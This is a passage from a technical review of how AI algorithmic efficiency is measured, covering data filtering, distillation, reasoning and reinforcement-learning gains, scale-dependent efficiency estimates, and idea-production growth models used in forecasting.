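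A 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to match most models of the same size trained on filtered text, but at 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model of why capacity matters. A linear predictor of rank $r$, meaning that it can represent at most $r$ independent patterns, has to learn several unrelated tasks. Its lowest possible error is

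$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the $j$th strongest pattern. If $r$ is too small, the predictor has to leave some patterns out, and junk can displace useful ones. Once $r$ covers every pattern, the sum is zero and junk costs nothing. This assumes that the predictor can tell the tasks apart. Plausible but false text, such as many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France, could still do harm.

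With more raw text, filtering remains worthwhile for longer training runs. Models with a billion parameters began to do better on unfiltered text than on the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near $10^{30}$ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs.

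Two methods of extrapolation gave similar answers but imply very different training runs. One assumes four passes through the text, which at $10^{30}$ FLOPs means about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which at the same compute means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. Both fits have an $R^2$ above 0.99, but so did the reproduction of Kaplan's mistaken rule. The full pool is also 24,000 times as large as the largest pool tested.

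In these experiments, the gain from applying a given filter to a fixed pool of text shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1. For frontier models this is only a projection, and filtering should remain useful for a long time.

A developer can also adjust the filter to the compute budget. Mohri and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Sachin Goyal and colleagues derived a scaling law for how strict a filter should be at each level of compute. Under this law, filtering should loosen as compute grows, but the evidence comes from models that combine images and text. With such a rule, the gain over unfiltered text can shrink towards 1 but needn't fall below it, because the developer can always choose not to filter.

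Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, could increase the supply of good text, which would move the crossover to a higher level of compute. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and how its gain changes with scale is unknown.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) provides training material for a smaller one (the student). Ordinary text shows the student only which token actually came next. The teacher can provide a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match them by minimizing

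$$-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

The student can learn from a single example of "she opened the" that "door", "window" and "letter" are all plausible, and how plausible each is. Alternatively, the teacher can generate complete answers for the student to train on, which is one form of synthetic data.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and took 3 percent of BERT's training compute to train. That looks like a 33-fold gain in compute efficiency, although a strict comparison would require equal performance.

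The figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which there would have been no DistilBERT. Let $T$ be the teacher's training compute, $s$ the student's, and $n$ the number of students that share the teacher. If a student without a teacher would need $T$ to perform as well, the gain is

$$\frac{T}{s+T/n}$$

With $s = 0.03T$, a single student has a gain of 0.97, a slight loss. With ten students the gain is 7.7, and with a hundred it is 25. The teacher must also compute predictions for the student's training text. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, this takes more than three times as much arithmetic as the student's own training.

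A developer who already has a good teacher model can reasonably ignore the compute used to train it. In a history of algorithmic efficiency, however, leaving out that compute means crediting its effects to better algorithms. If teachers get larger every year and developers distil each one into a student of the same size, the students will improve at a fixed training budget even without any new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the related proposal that distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality has become so much cheaper.

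The DistilBERT result comes from one small teacher and one small student, so it doesn't show how the gain from distillation changes with scale. A useful scaling curve would have to account for the teacher's compute as well as the student's, because the same student budget can give very different results with different teachers.

### The gain from early reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics exercise, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

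Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models*, estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted a curve relating compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its actual compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

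The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training. Newer non-reasoning models have better algorithms as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes extra compute look more valuable and the gain from reasoning look smaller. The gain also varies by task. For one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on a mathematics test as on the science questions, and about a tenth of the tests examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

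Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which would make each worth a factor of about 3. Longer thinking isn't a saving in training compute. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which the developer or user has to pay for with every question.

Reasoning training used little compute in these early models, probably less than 20 percent of the total used for the ordinary model, but the amount has grown quickly since. If it equalled pretraining compute, a tenfold gain measured in pretraining compute would be only a fivefold gain in total training compute. The estimate compares models of similar size from a short period, so it doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale.

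### Slopes and ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked at what happens when reinforcement learning itself gets more compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They described each method by the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

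Here $R$ is the success rate on problems held back from training, $R_0$ is its starting value, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the improvement has happened, and $B$ controls the steepness of the curve.

As with loss curves, the gain is constant if a method changes only $C_{\text{mid}}$ and varies as a power of compute if it changes $B$. A higher ceiling has the same effect as a lower loss floor, so the old method eventually can't match the new one.

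| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Rule for turning rewards into adjustments (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Batch size | Can change the ceiling |
| Continuous generation of new attempts during training | Faster improvement, similar ceiling |
| Order of problems, penalties for long answers, scaling of rewards | Mostly the speed of improvement |

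With a higher ceiling, the gain can grow quickly as compute increases. If both versions start at a success rate of 0.20, with $B = 1$ and the same $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is 1.6 when the old version has compute $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 4 with ten times as much, and 29 with a hundred times as much.

Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better at small compute budgets can end up worse at large ones. A curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. This is good evidence that some gains grow with reinforcement-learning compute, though a doubling is a short extrapolation, and the ceilings apply to a fixed model and set of problems. They measured compute in GPU-hours, so some of the gains come from better use of the hardware. Continuous generation, for instance, helps partly by reducing the time chips sit idle.

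### Whether reinforcement learning needs a capable base model

The training method itself gives a reason to expect a threshold. In the basic version that Khatri and colleagues describe, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, the difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ gets at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. For $p = 0.1$ that is 81 percent, but for $p = 0.001$ it is only 1.6 percent. The weaker model would spend nearly all its compute on attempts that teach it nothing.

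Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale, citing reports that small models stop improving much earlier than larger ones, but it calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This fits the idea that a stronger base model learns more from the same training. But the two models differ in design as well as size, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain them, much as the DistilBERT figure leaves out the compute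 used to train the teacher.

Even if there is a threshold, it needn't be a fixed amount of compute, because the formula depends on the success rate, which a developer can also raise by choosing easier problems or training the base model on better text. A small model trained on worked solutions might therefore benefit from reinforcement learning when a larger one trained on unselected web pages does not. To separate these effects, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models that differ only in pretraining compute, and count the compute of both stages.

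## Separating scale from time in measured progress

The experiments above measure one improvement at a time. Estimates of total progress, including the 22,000-fold figure, come from records of published models. Some researchers fit a formula that relates performance to training compute and release date. Others choose a fixed score and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over the years. With either method, it is hard to tell whether a gain came from a new idea or from an older one that saves more compute as training runs grow.

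### Fitting performance to compute and date

Ho and colleagues started from DeepMind's formula for loss, with one term for model size and one for training text, and made both terms shrink over time:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. The rates $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ describe how fast each part of the loss falls for models that stay the same size and use the same amount of text. A later model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. Compute is proportional to $ND$, so the two growth rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

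$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha_y/\alpha + \beta_y/\beta}$$

years. The preferred version sets $E$ to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and has separate values of $A$ and $B$ for each of the three test texts. Its central estimates are $\alpha = 0.068$, $\alpha_y = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_y = 0.036$. The denominator is then about 0.96, so the halving time is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. (The published median, from repeatedly resampling the data, is 8.4.)

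Only the combined rate was reasonably stable under resampling. When resampling raised one of the two separate rates, it lowered the other, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Taken literally, these estimates attribute nearly all the progress to better use of text, but they are too uncertain to establish this.

The two date factors contain neither $N$ nor $D$, so all models from the same date have the same efficiency multiplier, whatever their size. The method therefore assumes scale invariance, and the 22,000-fold figure depends on that assumption.

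The same assumption affects the estimate for the Transformer. Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers a Transformer's reducible loss by the same proportion at every size, and found a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to them, but it appears to be an older result by Hernandez and Brown, a 61-fold gain on English–French translation, which Ho and colleagues only quote. The 7.2-fold estimate also doesn't rule out the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2023. If the Transformer's advantage grew with model size, a constant couldn't represent that growth, and the fit would probably have attributed much of it to time.

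### Whether the exponents changed

Ho and colleagues knew that progress might also make the scaling curve steeper, and they tested several formulas that allow this. They judged each one by how well it predicted models left out of the fit:

| What the formula allows | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|
| Efficiency grows over time (the preferred version) | 0.0486 |
| Efficiency grows, and exponents change over time | 0.0486 |
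| Efficiency grows, and Transformers have their own exponents | 0.0501 |
| Only the exponents change over time | 0.0630 |
| No progress at all | 0.0631 |
| No progress over time, but Transformers have their own exponents | 0.0641 |

A formula in which only the exponents changed did no better than one that assumed no progress. When the formula allowed both kinds of change, growing efficiency accounted for most of the progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that the effect of changing exponents was negligible.

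That conclusion is weaker than it looks because of how the model lets the exponents change. It adds a constant times $\log Y$ to each exponent, with fitted constants of around 0.001 to 0.01. The appendix defines $Y$ only as the year, which could mean either the calendar year or the number of years since the start of the data. If $Y$ is the calendar year, $\log Y$ rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so constants of that size leave the exponents almost unchanged. If $Y$ counts years from the start of the data, a constant of 0.01 would add about 0.02 to an exponent of 0.068 over the period, which is a substantial change.

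The formulas with separate exponents for Transformers are a better test. The formula in the last row of the table comes close to attributing all progress to the Transformer's steeper scaling curve, and it predicts poorly. Something else must have improved over the period as well. But once the formulas also let efficiency grow with time, separate exponents make little difference to the error, so these data can't show whether the Transformer's curve is steeper.

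### Why larger budgets look like progress over time

Gundlach and colleagues use Epoch AI's trend line for notable models of the deep-learning era, along which training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. If every model lay exactly on such a line, each date would have only one level of compute, so nobody could separate the effect of compute from that of time.

Two explanations of the same record show the problem. In one, the exponent is 0.093, as in the Transformer fit, and algorithms don't improve at all. In the other, the exponent is 0.067, as in the LSTM fit, and algorithms become 1.73 times as efficient each year. Then

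$$4.1^{-0.093} = (4.1 \times 1.73)^{-0.067} = 0.877$$

so under both explanations the reducible loss of leading models falls by about 12 percent a year. A researcher who assumed the flatter curve would report 73 percent annual progress in algorithms, although nobody had invented anything.

Models away from the trend line could show which explanation is correct. Suppose developers trained one model with $10^{18}$ FLOPs in 2018 and another with the same compute in 2023. If there was no progress, both models reach the same loss. The other explanation holds that five years of progress act like 15 times as much compute, which would make the later model's reducible loss 17 percent lower.

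The 231 models in the 2024 study span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, so many of them lie off the trend, but they also differ in much besides size and date. Ho and colleagues list as a limitation that scale and new methods tend to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. When they tried to avoid this problem by fitting only non-Transformer models, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95 percent interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that models were becoming less efficient, so this subset provides little evidence about whether efficiency improved or declined.

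### Selection bias

Parker Whitfill raised a related objection in a 2025 note on selection bias. The 2024 formula treats all models from a given date as equally well designed, apart from their size and data. But some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much compute they use. If laboratories with better algorithms also train larger models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those algorithms to compute.

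A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, among models of the same year, one with ten times the average compute tends to have algorithms that are $10^{\rho}$ times as efficient. Let $\gamma$ be the annual growth of average compute and $\hat g$ the estimated growth of efficiency, both as natural logarithms. The true growth of efficiency is then

$$g = (1+\rho)\,\hat g + \rho\gamma$$

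If the estimated yearly gain is threefold and compute grows 4.1-fold, the true gain is 6.4-fold for $\rho = 0.3$ but only 1.4-fold for $\rho = -0.3$. A negative $\rho$ is possible if, for example, academic groups try clever methods on small models while companies build large models conservatively.

In his account of Whitfill's note for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, agrees that the bias could go in either direction and writes that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. He calls this potentially devastating for his own result. The note doesn't establish that progress was slow, since nobody has measured how closely compute and algorithmic quality correlate across laboratories.

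Scale-dependent algorithms create a similar pattern even if all laboratories use identical methods, because larger runs gain more from the same method. Compute and measured efficiency therefore rise together.

### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

Suppose a leading model reaches a certain score with $10^{24}$ FLOPs, and two years later another model reaches it with $10^{22}$. The required compute has fallen tenfold a year. This calculation doesn't use a formula for how performance depends on compute, or directly use the growth of frontier compute. If developers only kept training larger versions of the same Transformer, the compute needed for an old score would stop falling.

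A steady fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score is better evidence of new methods or data than an improvement at the frontier. The fall can still come partly from scale-dependent methods, which give larger gains at higher scores because those scores take more compute. One could test for scale dependence by checking whether the required compute falls faster for higher scores than for lower ones over the same years.

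Existing data are too sparse to test whether halving times differ between easy and hard scores. Ho and colleagues tracked models with about the same loss as three well-known ones and found halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The ranges of loss they used for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, yet the two rates differ by a factor of 2.5. That much noise between nearly equal levels of performance would make a real difference between easy and hard scores hard to detect.

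Estimates of yearly progress can be absurd when they are based on models released close together. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 240-million-fold in a year. It is more likely that OpenAI used its compute better than xAI did.

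Distillation can also make progress look faster than it is if the compute count leaves out the teacher model. Some studies in Epoch AI's review tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain the measured rate.

### Later estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into a single scale of capability, which allows comparisons over longer periods than any one test. Aaron Scher's 2025 study tracks the compute that later models need to catch up with earlier ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fit a statistical model. Epoch AI's 2026 review lists their results as follows:

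| Estimate | Method | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical fit | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main approach | Statistical fit to capability | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | Statistical fit to capability | 20 | 7–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct observation | Fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 |
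| Scher, median | Fixed capability | 16 | – |
| Scher, overall judgement | Informed guess | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Informed guess | 10 | 2–50 |

(The ranges for the two informed guesses are 80 percent intervals. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with updated data and is much wider than the one they published.)

These numbers measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the loss after pretraining. The later estimates use test scores, so they also include some gains from fine-tuning, reasoning training, and text chosen to suit the tests. Epoch AI's best guess is meant to cover all training compute, including the later phases, for which there are few public figures. Part of the rise from 3 to 10 or 20 may therefore come from measuring more kinds of improvement rather than from faster progress.

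None of the estimates isolates scale dependence. Epoch AI notes that the statistical fits tend to assume that efficiency gains do not depend on scale, while studies of fixed capability have too few good data points to identify such dependence reliably.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63 percent annual growth for a fixed Transformer design measured against an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, that would make up a little under half of a threefold annual gain, but only about a fifth of a tenfold gain. If progress is close to tenfold a year, most of it has to come from something other than training the same Transformer with more compute.

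Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved during the year before its review even though training compute grew little. It considers better data a more likely cause than scale-dependent algorithms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with the same training compute, and Epoch AI converts that difference into a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year. Comparing models with equal training compute removes the effect of compute growth, but the conversion depends on a curve fitted to other GPT models, whose methods also improved as the models grew.

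### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues took a different route and multiplied the gains from individual changes. Their total of about 3,360 for 2023 ($352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6$, with rounded factors) divides up as follows:

| Change | Factor at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the older allocation rule | 352 | 72% |
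| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts designs | 2 | 9% |
| Other components | about 1.28 | 3% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two factors make up the scale-dependent 88 percent. The total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, but nearly all of it came in 2017 or later, when the Transformer appeared and larger training runs increased its advantage.

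Gundlach and colleagues argue that the steady rise in measured efficiency may therefore reflect steady growth in compute more than steady invention. Part of the time effect in the 2024 formula would then be an effect of larger compute budgets. Their reconstruction shows how this could have happened, but it assumes the steep growth in the Transformer's gain that it uses to explain the trend.

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 estimate. It leaves out better datasets and tokenizers, which Gundlach and colleagues list as small-scale gains of about 3x and 1.6x. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 16,000 and almost close the gap. That agreement would mean little, because the LSTM extrapolation alone allows totals from 485 to 35,860 and the gains may overlap. The 22,000 estimate also comes from a formula that assumes scale invariance, so a reconstruction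 based on scale-dependent gains need not match it.

The dates don't match exactly either. Ho and colleagues calculated a 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, and extending their pace back to 2012 would make that gain about seven times larger. The reconstruction includes hardly any gain from those two extra years, so comparing the two over 2012 to 2023 would leave a nearly 50-fold gap instead of a 6.5-fold one.

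### Figures from the first version

The November 2025 version of the reconstruction gave a total of 6,930. The totals differ only because the revision halved the Transformer's extrapolated gain over the LSTM.

Later discussions still use the older figures. Forethought contrasts a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain if training compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. The 21,400 figure is the first version's total for a 2025 frontier of $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Forethought converts the two gains into halving times of about 7 and 13 months.

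If the compute budget is the Transformer's, the revised fits give a total gain of roughly 8,000 to 9,000 at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs and about 160 at $10^{18}$. The gain at the frontier falls by more than half, while the gain at fixed compute hardly changes. The halving time is still a little over 7 months at the frontier and about 13 months at fixed compute, so the difference in pace doesn't depend on which version of the fits is used.

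The first version gives a factor of only 20 for progress at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. The gap between 20 and 155 probably comes from which model is trained with that budget. In the revised fits, the modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM is a factor of 26 if the LSTM is trained with $10^{18}$ FLOPs and 91 if the Transformer is. Mixture-of-experts designs double both figures. On either reading, nearly all the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer. Without it, the reconstruction contains a gain of only a factor of about 2.6 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs for the whole period.

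### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could choose a typical training recipe from each of several years and train every recipe at several levels of compute, tuning the settings separately at each level. The recipe's year and the amount of compute would then vary independently, which they rarely do in historical records. Comparing the scaling curves of old and new recipes would show whether the efficiency gain changes with compute.

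A difference as large as the one between the LSTM and Transformer fits would be easy to detect with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, because the gain would rise about sevenfold over that range. A gain that grows by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute would be harder to detect, because it would rise by only a third. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, on the Transformer curve used earlier, that rise corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.03, which poor tuning could easily hide or imitate.

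The experiment should also vary the training text separately from the rest of the recipe, since better text could change the slope on its own. Patel and Han did this, but only with budgets up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so a complete history would also need an LSTM recipe.

Better records of released models would also help. When a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods and text, their results show how performance changes with compute at a single date. Comparing them with a later family trained with similar amounts of compute shows the progress at each size. For this, researchers would need to know how much compute went into every stage of training, including reinforcement learning and any teacher models, and developers rarely publish those figures.

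## The stock of ideas as a multiplier in growth models

Forecasters can't predict what would happen if developers did much more research from a record of past efficiency gains alone, so they borrow a model of invention from economics. The model represents everything researchers have discovered so far as a single variable, the idea stock $A$, which in AI multiplies training compute. This works if each discovery reduces the compute needed by the same factor in every training run. If old discoveries save more compute as runs grow, part of the measured growth in $A$ comes from larger training runs, and the model wrongly attributes it to new research.

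### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. With $R$ for research input, its central equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the idea stock. On the right:

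- $R$ is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the money spent on research.
- $\lambda$ determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.
- $\theta$ is a constant that fixes the units.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which match the median assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Doubling the research input then makes $A$ grow 1.5 times as fast, while each doubling of $A$ slows its growth by 16 percent. If the research input stayed constant, $A$ would grow at less than a fifth of its original rate after a thousandfold increase.

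Paul Romer's earlier model, from 1990, is the special case in which $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, where a fixed number of researchers keeps $A$ growing at a constant rate forever. When $\beta$ is above zero, steady growth requires a growing research input. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research input grows, which the model takes as given.

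If the research input grows at a steady rate $g_R$, the idea stock eventually grows at a steady rate $g_A$. For that to happen, the rise in $R^\lambda$ must exactly offset the fall in $A^{-\beta}$, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$ and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

For software, $r$ measures the returns to R&D. A value of 1.4 means that each doubling of research effort brings 1.4 doublings of efficiency, or a 2.6-fold increase. Forecasters usually define $r$ by cumulative effort. Under steady growth, this gives the same value as using current effort, because both grow at the same rate.

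The formula also makes $r$ easy to estimate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did so in 2020 by dividing the growth rate of an output by the growth rate of the research behind it. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, need ever more research to keep growing steadily.

Erdil and colleagues describe this ratio as a rough estimate. They also report that often no available measure of research input predicts progress better than a model in which research has no effect ($\lambda = 0$), which is the least such a measure should do. Estimates of $r$ are therefore unreliable even before considering training compute.

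### Applying the equation to AI

To use the equation for AI, Cunningham and colleagues define $A$ as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A model's capability then depends on its effective compute, $A \times C$.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, measures software in effective operations per actual operation. The starting value is 1, the initial growth rate is 70 percent a year, and the returns are 1.25. (To get $\beta = 0.32$, it divides a $\lambda$ of 0.4 by these returns, but it calculates the constant $\theta$ with a $\lambda$ of 0.14. The smaller $\lambda$ would imply returns of only 0.44.)

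Whitfill and Wu multiply the compute used to run AI systems by the same kind of variable. They assume that better algorithms raise effective training compute and effective research compute by the same proportion, so a single multiplier applies to the largest training runs and to any smaller ones used in research.

Researchers do not observe $A$ directly. They infer it from the improvement in capability that growth in compute cannot explain, much as economists infer productivity from the output growth that labour and capital cannot explain. The inferred value therefore includes the effects of anything the model leaves out. Erdil and colleagues give an example from economics, in which Jones (2022) adds a factor for badly allocated resources. This leaves less growth for ideas to explain, so the estimated returns to research fall even though the research input is the same. A gain that increases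 with training compute is another omitted factor, and including it changes the estimate in the same way.

### When one number is enough

If all known ideas together multiply compute by $A$, the reducible loss is $k(AC)^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ belong to the reference algorithm. In logarithms,

$$\ln(L-L_\infty) = \ln k - \alpha\ln A - \alpha\ln C$$

Ideas and compute appear in separate terms, a relationship economists call separable. If a new idea changes the exponent, its gain is a power of compute, so the value of $A$ depends on how much compute a training run uses.

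Separability doesn't require a power law. Replacing $C$ with $AC$ shifts any reference curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. $A$ can remain a single number after each discovery only if every discovery shifts the curve this way. The component changes tested on small Transformers come close to meeting this condition, but the move from LSTMs to Transformers does not, if the fitted exponents are right.

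### A multiplier that depends on compute

The simplest alternative makes $A$ a function of both ideas and compute:

$$A(I,C) = I\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $I$ is the gain from all known ideas at some fixed budget $C_0$, $C$ is the budget of the newer model, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the gain grows with $C$. If $\gamma = 0$, the equation reduces to the ordinary model. For the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the fitted exponents give $\gamma = 0.093/0.067 - 1 = 0.39$, so the gain rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

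Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$g_A = g_I + \gamma g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute. Measured efficiency can therefore grow even if researchers discover nothing, as long as budgets rise.

In this version the Jones equation should describe $I$, because only $I$ comes from new research. Someone who applies the ratio method to $A$ instead will calculate

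$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = r + \gamma\,\frac{g_C}{g_R}$$

The second term is the error. It is larger when the gain depends more strongly on scale and when compute grows faster than research effort.

The error can also be negative. In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu suggest that algorithms may lose quality as training runs grow, since a method that worked well for GPT-2 might work poorly for GPT-4. They say a depreciation term could represent this, but they do not include one. In the notation used here, $\gamma$ would then be negative, and the ordinary model would underestimate how much researchers had discovered.

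Treating $\gamma$ as constant is a simplification. When the Transformer replaced the LSTM, $\gamma$ rose, and efficiency jumped by an amount that depended on the compute budgets of the time. The efficiency gain from a discovery can therefore depend on compute, and even the modified equation does not represent this dependence.

### A growth-accounting example

Gundlach and colleagues express the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress as a 2.83-fold gain each year. They also calculate that a fixed Transformer design, trained with budgets that follow the historical trend, gains 1.63-fold a year over an LSTM. If the 2.83 includes all of this growth, new ideas account for the rest:

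| Source | Yearly factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Measured efficiency | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| Larger runs with existing ideas | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| New ideas | 1.74 | 0.55 |

New ideas account for 53 percent of the logarithmic growth. The research input is unchanged, so the estimated returns fall to 53 percent of their original value. An estimate of 1.4, which Forethought takes from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, would become 0.74.

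The two versions give the same efficiency growth for the past but predict different effects from more research. Suppose the growth rate of research effort doubled while training compute kept to its trend. Once growth had settled at its new pace, efficiency would rise 8-fold a year ($2.83^2$) in the ordinary model. In the modified model it would rise 4.9-fold a year ($1.74^2 \times 1.63$), because only the contribution of new ideas would speed up.

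### How much of the correction survives

The fall from 1.4 to 0.74 depends on several premises. The most important is that the 2.83 figure includes the whole scale effect as new ideas. This premise cannot be tested with the historical data because budgets rose steadily over time. If the advantage of larger runs was already attributed to compute in the fit behind the 2.83, no correction is needed. If half of the scale effect was attributed to the passing of time, the corrected returns would be about 1.07.

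The two growth rates also cover different periods. The 2.83-fold rate is an average for 2012 to 2023, but the 1.63-fold rate applies only to Transformers, which did not exist before 2017. Six years of growth at 1.63-fold a year averages 1.31-fold a year over the full eleven years. New ideas would then contribute 2.17-fold a year, and the returns would be 1.04.

| Years with a scale effect | All of it counted as ideas | Half counted as ideas |
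|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| 2017–2023 only | 1.04 | 1.22 |

The lower row fits the history better. This is compatible with the finding that scale-dependent inventions account for 88 percent of the reconstructed progress, because that figure includes the gain each invention brought when it arrived. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the move to the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 77 at 2017 budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. Larger runs therefore added a further factor of about 4.6, or 19 percent of the total logarithmic gain.

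This share depends on the budget at which one values the invention. Extending the fitted lines down to 2012 budgets gives the early Transformer a gain of only about 9. At that budget, the invention deserves less credit, and growth in compute accounts for about 45 percent of the total.

The size of the scale effect is uncertain too. Using the rounded exponents raises it from 1.63 to 1.73 a year, which would lower the fully corrected returns from 0.74 to 0.66. The returns would be 0.90 if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and 0.38 if it were a quarter larger.

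The example also mixes two fields, because the 1.4 comes from computer vision and the correction comes from language models. Cunningham and colleagues give an estimate closer to language models. They use threefold yearly growth in efficiency and roughly threefold yearly growth in both research staff and experiment compute, which gives returns of $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. Subtracting the whole scale effect for every year would reduce this to 0.56.

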